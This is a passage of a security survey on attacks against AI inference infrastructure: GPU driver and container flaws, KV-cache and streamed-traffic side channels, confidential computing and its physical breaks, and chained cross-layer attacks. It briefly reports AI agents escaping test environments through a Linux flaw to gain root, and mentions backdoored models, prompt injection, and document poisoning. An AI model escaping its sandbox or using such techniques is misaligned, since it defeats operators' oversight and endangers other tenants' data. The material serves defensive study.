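The last three are proposed changes to drivers or hardware that an operator can't switch on today. Checks in the driver would be the simplest, because the driver would only need to copy each message to a safe place and confirm that its values are within bounds before using them. Authentication codes would work like the HMAC on TensorRT-LLM's messages, with the hardware rejecting any page table entry that no longer matches its code.

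An operator can turn off unified memory, though some programs depend on it. Lin and colleagues also suggest limiting the use of small pages, so that placing page tables would take 16 to 256 times as much memory. This might stop GPUBreach but not every attack of this type, because GDDRHammer worked with ordinary 2-megabyte pages. Hu and colleagues filled the tables without small pages by making many virtual addresses refer to the same physical memory, which uses up table entries but little memory.

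### Driver flaws without a hardware fault

An ordinary bug in the driver can give an attacker the same control as GPUBreach does. The driver accepts requests from every program that is allowed to use the GPU, and part of it runs in the operating-system kernel, so a mistake there can affect the whole machine.

TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes 14 flaws that NVIDIA fixed in May 2026. The most severe, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 out of 10 and was in the Linux driver, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council. It was a use-after-free bug, meaning the driver freed a piece of memory but kept using its address. If an attacker obtains that memory before the driver uses it again, the driver may act on data the attacker put there. The possible results include running code and gaining higher privileges.

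Another of the flaws, CVE-2026-24190, affected Windows and Linux and allowed improper access to GPU resources. Secualive's *NVIDIAのgpu display driverにおける認証の欠如に関する脆弱性* (2026) lists the requirements for an attack as access to the machine and low privileges, with no action needed from another user. Any customer who can run programs on a shared GPU server already meets these requirements. Two more of the flaws, in the unified memory software on Linux, could make a system unavailable.

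On 30 September, NVIDIA disclosed many more vulnerabilities than it had in May. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 114 CVEs, 98 of them in the GPU driver. NVIDIA rated 63 of the driver flaws high severity and 35 medium. The increase may reflect more thorough searching, but an operator who had installed only the May update still had many known flaws to fix.

These flaws are probably a more immediate concern than Rowhammer for most operators, because they do not require weak memory cells and the products affected in May included NVIDIA's Tesla line for data centres. An update can completely remove a driver flaw, but not a weakness in the memory. When NVIDIA released an earlier round of fixes in 2025, heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* reported no known attacks but advised administrators not to wait too long to install them.

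### Containers and virtual machines

Many cloud services run customers' programs in containers. A container packages a program with its libraries and limits which files and other programs it can access. All containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, including the GPU driver, so an attacker who exploits a driver flaw from inside a container may gain control of the whole machine.

The software that connects a container to the GPU can also have flaws. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit makes the driver's files available inside a container and runs helper programs on the host as the container starts. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw rated 9.0 out of 10. One of the helpers ran as root but accepted environment variables (program settings) from the container's image, the package of files from which the container starts. Without needing a bit flip or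 memory bug, an attacker could set a variable that made the helper load a library from the image and run its code as root outside the container.

The attacker had to get the service to start a malicious image, but many AI cloud services let customers supply their own images. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8. Updating the GPU driver alone would not have fixed it, because the toolkit is a separate package.

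A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own operating-system kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. GPU sharing adds to this software. NVIDIA's vGPU, for example, uses a host program called the Virtual GPU Manager to divide a physical GPU among several virtual machines. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes a flaw that could let a malicious virtual machine overflow a buffer in this program and possibly run code there. In August 2025, CISA listed no known exploitation of the flaw. The protection virtual machines give customers who share a GPU this way therefore depends on the operator keeping the vGPU software up to date.

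### Time-shared, partitioned and dedicated GPUs

With time-sharing, programs take turns on a GPU while their data stays in its memory. The page tables are the main barrier between them, so one corrupted table can expose everyone's data. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs run at the same time instead, and Lin and colleagues list GPUBreach as applicable there too. This kind of sharing is cheap because one customer can use capacity that another leaves idle. But programs may have to wait for each other, and a memory error that forces a reset interrupts all of them.

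A partitioned GPU gives each tenant a fixed share of the hardware. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which would have stopped GPUHammer, gives each partition its own processing cores and memory channels. The feature is mainly available on server GPUs, and nobody has established whether GPUBreach could work with it turned on. The partitions are not completely separate, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks from one partition to another. Partitions assigned to containers on the same host also share a driver.

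The main drawback of partitioning is wasted capacity. An A100 with 40 gigabytes can be split into at most seven partitions of 5 gigabytes each. A model with 14 gigabytes of weights requires a 20-gigabyte partition, and only two of those fit on the card. If one tenant is idle, the other can't use its memory or cores.

When a customer has a dedicated GPU, the remaining risk is an attack on the host. The operator can reduce this risk by assigning the whole GPU to the customer's virtual machine and using the IOMMU to limit the GPU to that machine's memory. The NVIDIA driver then runs inside the virtual machine, so a customer who used an attack like GPUBreach's on the driver would only gain control of a system they already control. They would need another flaw to reach the host.

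| Arrangement | What separates tenants on the GPU | What tenants may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | Page tables | Memory banks, the driver and interruptions from resets | Waiting for other programs |
| Partitioned GPU | Page tables, plus separate cores and memory channels | The driver and some GPU hardware | Fixed sizes and unused capacity |
| Dedicated GPU in a virtual machine | Each tenant has a different GPU | The host and its virtualisation software | Paying for the whole GPU while it is idle |

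If a customer needs a dedicated GPU for two hours a day, it sits idle for the other 22 unless the provider rents it to someone else in between. That idle time may cost more than a small test model is worth. The expense is easier to justify for valuable weights or confidential prompts, especially if the alternative is a time-shared workstation card with ECC turned off.

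## What running a model reveals, and what confidential computing hides

A side channel lets an observer learn about a model or its users from a computation's running time, power use, memory traffic or message lengths. The attacks on parsers and page tables in earlier sections copied data out of memory, but a side channel does not require reading anyone else's memory, and it can exist even when every layer works as its designers intended.

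Many side channels come from optimisations. A program that did exactly the same work for every input would reveal nothing through its running time, but it would waste computation. Some systems save time by skipping multiplications by zero. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) describe an attack that used the resulting timing differences to predict a network's answer. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) similarly attributes leaks from network traffic to efficiency rather than to a defect in the encryption.

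*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) ranks attackers by their access, from remote users to people who can touch the hardware. For example, anyone with an account can time a chatbot's answers, but measuring a chip's power use usually requires being next to the chip.

### Faster answers from a shared cache

If an inference server reuses one tenant's KV cache for another tenant's request, the second answer starts sooner. Suppose a server needs 20 milliseconds for any request, plus 0.05 milliseconds for each prompt token it has to process. A clinic uses a form of 2,000 tokens in which only the diagnosis varies, and the diagnosis comes after the first 400 tokens. Shortly after the clinic submits a form, an attacker who knows the template sends a copy with a guessed diagnosis and measures the time to the first token:

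Wrong guess: 20 + 1,600 × 0.05 = 100 milliseconds

Right guess: 20 + 0 × 0.05 = 20 milliseconds

After a wrong guess, the server can reuse only the first 400 tokens, because the keys and values of all later tokens depend on the diagnosis. If the diagnosis came at the end of the form, a right guess would save only one block of 16 tokens, or 0.8 milliseconds, which normal variation in network delay could easily hide. The attacker can't average out this variation by repeating the request, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache and makes later attempts fast even if the guess was wrong.

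Real differences can be just as large. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured 149.6 milliseconds for a new prompt on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, and 32.8 milliseconds when the cache already held a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens.

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the cache to reconstruct other users' prompts in a simulated service on an A100. They needed only an ordinary user's access. The server, SGLang, prioritized waiting requests that shared the most text with the cache, so the order of the answers showed them which guess was right. By guessing one token at a time, they recovered all or part of the user's input in 99% of cases when they knew the template, and succeeded in 95% of cases without background knowledge. With the template, 60 requests were enough to find a person's gender, age, weight and height.

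Servers that match whole blocks make free text much harder to recover. With blocks of 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 152,000, an attacker would have to choose among about 10⁸³ possible blocks. But Addagada points out that block matching does not protect forms. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and checking whether a particular account is in the cache takes a single request.

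The signal is also weaker on a busy server. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates the severity of the timing leak in vLLM at only 2.6 out of 10, although an advisory from OSV (2025) reports an AUC of 0.99 when requests share their first 8 tokens. AUC is the probability that a random cached request is faster than a random uncached one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured an AUC of just 0.65 on a vLLM server with real users. Adding artificial traffic lowered it to 0.53, though it rose again to 0.57 at the highest load. The server ran on a small NVIDIA GB10 system, so the exact figures may not apply to a large data centre. Abu Bakar does not consider heavy traffic a defence, and an attacker can wait until traffic is light.

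### Which services share a cache

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, so an accidental match with another user's text was practically impossible. They compared the response times of new prompts with those of prompts that repeated the first 95% of an earlier one. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared at least one model's cache among all customers. After the researchers reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

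A reseller can undo the separation a provider keeps between its customers' caches. According to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. Many customers reach these providers through relays, resellers that forward requests to several companies' models. If a relay uses one provider account for all its customers, the provider treats them as a single customer and lets them share a cache.

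Many providers report how many tokens came from the cache, so Sun and colleagues could test for leaks without measuring time. In their test, Alice sends a long random text, Bob sends the same text through another account, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated text. If the reported counts are zero, high, high and zero, Bob has read from Alice's cache. They found such leaks for 12 of 28 model listings on OpenRouter, a large relay. On one route, they also recovered a planted secret with 65,536 possible values, one piece at a time. Reconstructing an ordinary private prompt would be harder, because the attacker would have far more possibilities to test and the cached text might disappear before the attack finished.

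### The cost of separate caches

If each customer has a different salt, a stranger's request never matches the customer's blocks, and the timing difference disappears. The server must then process and store the same text separately for each customer. The example model from the first section needs 131 kilobytes per token, so a 2,000-token set of instructions takes up about 262 megabytes. If 100 customers use the same instructions, separate caches need about 26 gigabytes for data that a shared cache stores once.

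*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that separating customers' caches delayed the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports a delay of about 45% for a 14-billion-weight model under moderate load. The results differ partly because the delay depends on how much text customers' prompts have in common. Separation adds almost no delay when the prompts are entirely different.

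A more efficient method is to share the public beginning of a prompt and apply the salt only where private text starts. Addagada estimates that this would keep 92.8% of the time saved by full sharing for a prompt with 2,000 public tokens and 119 private ones. Sun and colleagues calculate a cost increase of 1.7% to 2.5% for typical coding assistants. Neither figure comes from a running commercial service, and the method still depends on correctly identifying where the private text begins. Chu and colleagues use automatic classifiers to do this, and add monitoring in case a classifier mistakes private text for public.

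Yan and Zhang keep the shared cache but delay answers when they suspect an attack. Their system counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive beginning. When the count passes a limit, it holds back answers long enough to make them look uncached, while the GPU continues with other work. With this defense in place, three published attacks did little better than guessing. However, it depends on attackers making many attempts, and Yan and Zhang do not claim that it hides what the first few reveal. It therefore offers little protection against someone who wants to check a single account number, which is a reason to prefer separate caches for medical or financial records.

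### Topics from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Many chatbots send each token as soon as the model produces it. If each message contains a fixed 100 bytes in addition to the token, the tokens "Money", " laundering" and " is" produce messages of 105, 111 and 103 bytes. Anyone who can record the traffic, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can see these sizes. In a 2024 study cited by Zhou and colleagues, Weiss and colleagues used such lengths to reconstruct 29% of commercial assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%.

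In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recognise one sensitive topic in the traffic of 28 commercial models. They asked each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes of the messages and the time between them. Their measure combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score just under 50% on this mixture. For 13 of the models, the best classifier scored at least 98%. Message size was usually more informative than timing.

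A real eavesdropper would face a much harder problem, because few conversations concern any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or project that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, classifiers could still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations for 17 models without a false alarm. The experiment was too small to support this, because a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.026%. At that rate, it would raise about 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 conversations and make at most 0.2 correct detections. McDonald and Bar Or also warn that their projections go beyond the test data. An eavesdropper could become more certain by watching the same person over many conversations.

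The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some others declined or did not reply. Paganini's *AI chat privacy at risk* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft added text of random length to each message, and that Mistral did something similar. In a test on GPT-4o mini, Microsoft's padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or consider the remaining risk impractical to exploit with current methods, but the score is still far above guessing, and their classifiers improved with more training data.

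Sending tokens in groups of five protected most of the models tested, though it helped much less with GPT-4o mini. A provider can also wait until the answer is complete and send it all at once. This hides the individual token lengths but still reveals the total length, and users wait longer to start reading.

An eavesdropper can also identify the model from its traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) distinguished ten open models with 97.7% accuracy and six categories of prompt with 76.7% accuracy. Guessing would score 10% and 17%. They ran the models themselves, used only 60 different prompts, and trained the classifier on every model and category it had to recognise. An eavesdropper watching unfamiliar models or padded traffic would probably do worse.

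### Network structure from memory traffic

Different kinds of layer read and write different amounts of data, so a record of a GPU's memory traffic can reveal a network's structure. In *DeepSniffer* (2020), Xing Hu, Ling Liang and colleagues trained a program to translate such records from an off-the-shelf NVIDIA GPU into a list of layers. They built substitute models with the recovered structure and used them to make adversarial examples. These fooled the target model 75.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% for examples made without knowing the structure.

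When two programs compete for the same GPU, each can slow the other down, and an attacker can sometimes use these delays to learn about a model without observing the memory directly. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack called Leaky DNN that recovered details of a network's layers from delays as a GPU switched between programs. They also describe *Spy in the GPU-box*, which used competition for a cache to observe a program on another GPU. That experiment ran on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a data-centre server with eight GPUs, but the GPUs are now several generations old and the neural network was very small.

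The structure is also less secret than it was in 2020. Anyone can read it in the configuration file of an open-weight model, and many language models have similar designs. The weights are far more valuable, but this kind of memory traffic does not reveal them directly.

### Weights from power and radio signals

Power use can reveal a model's weights because the amount of power a chip uses depends slightly on the numbers it handles. Suppose a chip uses more power when a product has more ones in binary. To find out whether a hidden weight is 3 or 5, an attacker sends the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7.

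| Hidden weight | Results for the four inputs | Number of ones in each result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 |

The weight is 3 if power use peaks at the third input and 5 if it peaks at the second. Real measurements are noisy, so an attacker needs many of them for each weight, but does not have to guess all the weights at once.

Chips also emit faint radio signals that vary with their activity. BarraCUDA, another attack that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, used a probe close to an NVIDIA GPU to recover the weights of convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers. The targets were small Jetson boards, made for products such as robots and cameras, which may sit where a stranger can reach them. A data-centre GPU is behind locked doors and runs many more calculations at once. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated recovering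 a large language model's weights from the power use or radio signals of a current data-centre GPU.

### Data left in GPU memory

*LeftoverLocals* (2024), by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits, describes a leak that was simpler to exploit. Each part of a GPU has a small, fast memory in which a kernel keeps temporary results. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this memory before another program's kernel started, so the second program could read what the first had left there.

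On an AMD gaming card, the researchers collected about 181 megabytes of leftover data during a single request to a language model with seven billion weights. The data included the inputs to the model's last layer. The attacker knew which open model the victim was using, so they could recover the answer by repeating the last calculation with the public weights. The attack required a program on the same GPU but no special privileges. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected. Clearing the memory between kernels closes the leak but slows the GPU somewhat.

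### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing protects data from a machine's operator while programs are using the data. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a program normally has to decrypt them into memory, where the host computer's administrator can read them.

On CPUs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. It also prevents the host's software from changing the virtual machine's memory unnoticed.

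NVIDIA added a similar protection to its Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs. The H100 blocks the host from reading its memory. It does not encrypt that memory, which is hard to tap because it is in the same package as the processor. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other, so the host can pass on prompts and weights but cannot read them.

A customer needs evidence that these protections are on before sending anything confidential. Attestation provides it in the form of a signed statement about the hardware and software:

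1. The customer sends a random number, which prevents the operator from replaying an old statement.
2. The processor adds hashes of its firmware and the software that the virtual machine started with, and signs everything with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
4. If everything matches, the customer sends the data, encrypted so that only the attested virtual machine can read it.

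The GPU produces its own signed statement in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues cite measurements on Hopper GPUs in which confidential computing slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%, and hardly at all for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the CPU and GPU, and larger models spend relatively more of their time calculating.

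Cryptographic methods can hide the prompt without relying on protected hardware, but they are far slower. PUMA, one system that Zhou and colleagues review, split the computation among three parties and needed about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights, so a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Of the two approaches, only confidential computing is practical for large models today. However, customers can't turn it on themselves, and they can check the attestation only if the provider shares it.

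### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on CPU memory encryption, each using a device placed between the processor and its memory modules.

*Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, used a device that cost about $50 to redirect memory addresses on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. *WireTap*, by Seto, Duran and colleagues, also worked on DDR4 and recovered an attestation key from Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs instead of virtual machines. In October, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended this approach to the newer DDR5 memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack worked against both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

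TEE.fail works because these processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way. Suppose a program writes a secret to the same address one bit at a time. An observer who records the encrypted values A, B, B, A can't tell which stands for 0 and which for 1, but knows the secret is either 0110 or 1001. By recording encrypted values while a processor created signatures, the researchers recovered secret keys, including an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine.

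A stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen prompt because its holder can sign false statements. The researchers could make an unprotected machine appear protected. They also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing this way, although they did not read the GPU's own memory. Customers rely on statements from both the CPU and the GPU, so a customer who accepts a false CPU statement could send prompts or weights to a machine whose operator can read them.

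Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. That is consistent with their documentation, but it leaves a gap for customers who distrust the provider, which has physical access to the machines. Confidential computing still protects against other tenants, network intruders, and administrators who can't enter the data centre. Customers who need protection from the provider also have to rely on locked rooms, cameras and independent inspections, or run the model on their own hardware.

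### Side channels under confidential computing

Encrypting memory does not change how long a computation takes or how long its messages are, so several of the side channels described above remain open.

| Side channel | Who can use it | Largest hardware on which it has worked | Does confidential computing close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared KV cache | Any customer of the service | Data-centre GPUs and commercial services | No, if customers share the protected server |
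| Sizes and timing of streamed messages | Anyone who can record the traffic | Commercial services | No |
| Competition for GPU memory | A program on the same server | Older data-centre GPUs, with a small network | Only partly |
| Power use and radio signals | Someone next to the device | Small GPUs, for recovering weights | No |
| Uncleared GPU memory | A program on the same GPU | A gaming card, in the published attack on a language model | Yes, if each customer has a separate GPU |

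The first two in the table need the least access and are the only ones that researchers have demonstrated against commercial language-model services. An operator who adds confidential computing therefore still needs separate caches and padded messages.

### What attestation does not show

Attestation identifies the software that started on a machine. Like a signature on a model file, it can be valid even if the model has a backdoor. It also doesn't show whether the model gives accurate answers, refuses dangerous requests or resists adversarial examples.

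Attestation may not identify the model, because a virtual machine often starts with only the inference server and loads the weights later. The hashes then cover the server but not the weights. The operator can fix this by having the server check the weights against a hash included in the attested software. A customer can then confirm that the provider is using the tested version rather than a cheaper or more heavily quantized one.

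Hashes are also of little use to a customer who doesn't know what the software does. An attested server could still save every prompt and send it to the provider. Apple publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute service, so outside researchers can look for such behaviour and a user's device can check that a server is running a published version.

Finally, the statement describes only the software at startup. If an attacker later takes over the inference server through a malicious image, the attacker's code runs inside the protected virtual machine and can read the decrypted prompts. The startup hashes don't change, so a new attestation would still look normal.

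## How a weakness at one layer causes harm at another

Suppose a self-driving car's camera photographs a stop sign and the classifier labels it a speed-limit sign. The wrong label doesn't reveal which layer is at fault. Someone may have altered the sign, exploited a bug in the program that decodes the image, or supplied a model with a backdoor that becomes active when the model is compiled. A bit may have flipped in one of the weights, or someone may have tampered with the library that multiplies the model's matrices.

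### One wrong label and five causes

| Cause | What the attacker needs | How long it lasts | What it affects | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Control of the input, and the model's weights or a similar model | As long as the altered input is in use | Answers to that input, often from similar models too | A person or another sensor that identifies the sign correctly |
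| Memory bug in the image decoder | A way to send the program a malformed file | One request, or longer if the attacker takes over the program | Every model the program serves | Decoding the same file with a patched decoder |
| Backdoor switched on by compilation | Control of the model file and knowledge of the compiler | Until the operator replaces the model | One model, in every copy compiled the same way | Comparing the original and compiled models on an input with the trigger |
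| Flipped weight | A program that shares the same memory hardware, with weak cells in it | Until someone reloads the model | One loaded copy and all its users | ECC in most cases, or a hash of the loaded weights |
| Altered library | A malicious release, or write access to GPU memory | Until someone reinstalls or reloads the library | Every model that uses the altered code | A hash of the installed files, or test questions if only the copy in GPU memory has changed |

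Each check misses most of the other causes. Hashing the loaded weights, for example, reveals nothing about an adversarial image, because the weights are exactly as they should be. An operator who has saved the image can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time:

1. Hash the loaded weights before doing anything else, because a restart destroys this evidence.
2. Run the image through the original, uncompiled model on a trusted machine with an up-to-date decoder. If the label is still wrong, the cause is in the image or the model itself.
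3. If the label is right there, restart the server, reload the model and try again. If this corrects the label, something in memory had probably changed.
4. If the label is still wrong, replace the decoder, the compiled program and the library one by one.

If a model mislabels an input only some of the time, the cause may be a change in batch size rather than an attack, since this can change which of two nearly tied labels scores higher.

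### How far a fault spreads

A fault can harm anything that depends on the faulty part, and lower layers usually have more depending on them. Suppose a server with one GPU runs three models, each with 1,000 users. An adversarial image changes the answer to one request. A corrupted weight can affect the 1,000 users of one model, and an altered matrix library can affect all 3,000. A corrupted page table can expose every program on the GPU.

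Many low-level faults do no harm, but serious damage is more common than researchers once assumed. Hong (2021), in *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective*, examined 19 image classifiers. Most had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit cut accuracy by more than 90%. Hong estimates that 40% to 50% of a model's weights contain a bit that would cut accuracy by more than 10% if flipped. Machine-learning researchers had believed that networks tolerate small changes to their weights, and systems researchers had considered random bit flips an ineffective attack.

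The number of machines a fault affects depends on how many copies of the faulty part are in use, not on which layer the part is in. A Rowhammer attack changes memory on one machine. A backdoored model with 10,000 downloads can misbehave on thousands of machines, even though the model is the top layer. A malicious release of a popular package, such as the LiteLLM versions of March 2026, can affect many machines and many models on each.

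Harm can also travel down the stack. A malicious model file can take over the software that loads it, because the loader also depends on the file. In the Ollama flaw, the server accepted a false tensor size in an uploaded file without checking it and leaked its memory contents. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) quotes a Cyera researcher who warns that engineers often connect Ollama to coding tools, whose output passes through the same memory.

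An input can burden the hardware without exploiting any bug. Some networks save time by stopping early when an image is easy to classify. Hong altered images slightly to keep these networks from stopping early, which removed 90% to 100% of the savings. When a small device and a cloud server shared the work, delays grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5. Language models have a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that hides decoy problems in documents a reasoning model reads. It slowed models by a factor of up to 46 without changing their answers, so checking only the answers would not reveal the attack.

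The model may also exploit flaws in the layers below it. In 2026, AI agents left their test environments. They reportedly used a Linux flaw to gain root access within an OpenAI environment, according to SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*.

### How one attack supplies the access for another

Many attacks assume that the attacker already has something, such as a program on the victim's GPU or knowledge of the network's structure. Another attack can often provide it. In their 2024 systematization, Banerjee and colleagues collected combinations of this kind and distinguished four kinds of access:

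- Remote software access: the attacker can only send requests, for example through a public interface.
- Privileged software access: the attacker controls the operating system or the software that manages virtual machines, as a cloud administrator does.
- Digital hardware access: the attacker can observe the hardware through software, for example from a program on the same machine.
- Physical hardware access: the attacker can touch the machine.

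The list runs from the weakest attacker to the strongest, but the order isn't strict. For example, a tenant on a shared GPU has digital access to the hardware but lacks an administrator's powers. GPUBreach used Rowhammer to turn that access into administrator powers.

In one case that Banerjee and colleagues describe, an attacker who wants to copy a model can send it questions and uses a side channel to learn its structure. The attacker then trains several networks with that structure on the model's answers until one is about as accurate as the original. Hong used a side channel, the timing of a processor's cache, to recover the structure of one network and the data-preparation steps of another without error.

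In another attack, a malicious software package on the victim's server sends a hidden signal whenever a layer of the neural network starts. The attacker's own program, running on the same hardware, uses these signals to separate useful timing measurements from noise. Similarly, a database flaw can enable ConfusedPilot, an attack that makes a model repeat false information from a company's documents. The attacker must be able to add documents, and SQL injection, which hides commands for a database in ordinary input, can provide that ability.

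Banerjee and colleagues built these cases from separately published attacks and discussed the more complex chains only qualitatively. In one hypothetical example, a prompt triggers a library bug, which causes repeated memory reads that flip bits in the model's weights. The example shows how the layers could interact, but it is not evidence that such an attack would work.

Real software contains simpler combinations, such as the LiteLLM command flaw and the Starlette flaw that removes the need for a valid key. CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw as exploited in June and added the Starlette flaw on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Attackers have therefore used both flaws, but the listings do not show that anyone combined them.

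An attacker may also get around the restrictions on one component by attacking another. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs AI agents in a restricted environment, had a flaw that let a malicious website reach an Ollama inference server on the user's machine. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Attack Surfaces and Supply Chain Threats Define the Week*, the website could permanently alter the model the agent used. The attacker did not have to break through the agent's restrictions because the server was a separate target.

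A mathematical guarantee may cover only one component of a system. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a model's output can reveal about any single training record. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which this guarantee held for the model, but the steps that removed duplicate training data and filtered outputs still leaked such information because the guarantee didn't cover them.

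Severity scores usually rate one flaw at a time, so they are poorly suited to such combinations. The address leak in vLLM is rated only medium, although it can help an attacker run code on the server. Banerjee and colleagues make the same point about bit flips. A few random flips may do nothing to a model with billions of weights, but they can be destructive if an algorithm finds the critical bits to flip. They call for scores that account for the attacker's access, the asset at risk and the effect on the whole system.

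### The odds of a three-step attack

Suppose an attacker has to break into a company's gateway, use an outdated driver to take control of the GPU server behind it, and alter the matrix library there without being noticed. For illustration, let each step work against half of all companies. If the steps are independent, the whole attack works against

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

of them. Independence means that success at one step doesn't change the odds of the next. Without it, each later probability has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded:

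P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

A company that leaves its gateway unpatched probably neglects its drivers too. Suppose half of all companies are careless, and each step works against 90% of them but only 10% of the careful ones. Each step still works against half of all companies, but the whole attack now works against

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

This is nearly three times the first answer. The first answer can also be too high. If breaking into the gateway often sets off an alarm, the operator may stop the attacker before the next step. If this cuts the success rate of the driver step from 50% to 25%, the whole attack works only 6.25% of the time.

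The same reasoning applies to defences. If three protections each miss half of all attacks and fail independently, 12.5% of attacks get past all three. If they always fail together, for example because an attacker can turn them all off with one stolen password, 50% get through.

### Which layers real attackers use

The attacks documented in 2025 and 2026 mostly exploited ordinary flaws in the software around the model. Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into three kinds of AI software: a LiteLLM gateway, the document-search system RAGFlow and the workflow tool Kestra. The attackers got in by different routes but had similar aims. They wanted to steal passwords and keys, keep their access, and make money from the victims' computing power.

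CISA has added several flaws in AI software to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. In May 2026, it added an SQL injection flaw in the part of LiteLLM that checks keys. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers began using the flaw within days of its publication. CISA added LiteLLM's command flaw in June and a third LiteLLM flaw, which let an attacker log in with a made-up token, in September. It also added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that let attackers run code without an account, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

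Some of these attacks could reach machines that were not open to the internet. Ray, a framework that spreads machine-learning work across many computers, had a check meant to block web browsers based on how they identified themselves, but Firefox and Safari could get past it. A malicious website could therefore run code on the computer of a developer who visited it while running Ray. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the flaw, which had been public since November 2025. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers stole credentials by making MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments and models, send requests to internal addresses.

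Security companies also run honeypots, which are decoy services that record attacks. Techzine reports 35,000 attack sessions against such decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, or about 972 a day. Pillar Security, which discovered the campaign, found that criminals were looking for exposed AI services, checking that they worked and selling access to them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a separate study, describes attacks adapted to the internals of each service. Both companies sell security products and so have an interest in reporting threats, but Microsoft's investigations and CISA's catalogue are consistent with their findings.

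Attackers also target the model layer. Wiz recorded prompt injection against its decoys, and criminals have published malicious model files on Hugging Face. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found 212 malicious services on underground markets. The sellers had either jailbroken public models or used models without safety rules.

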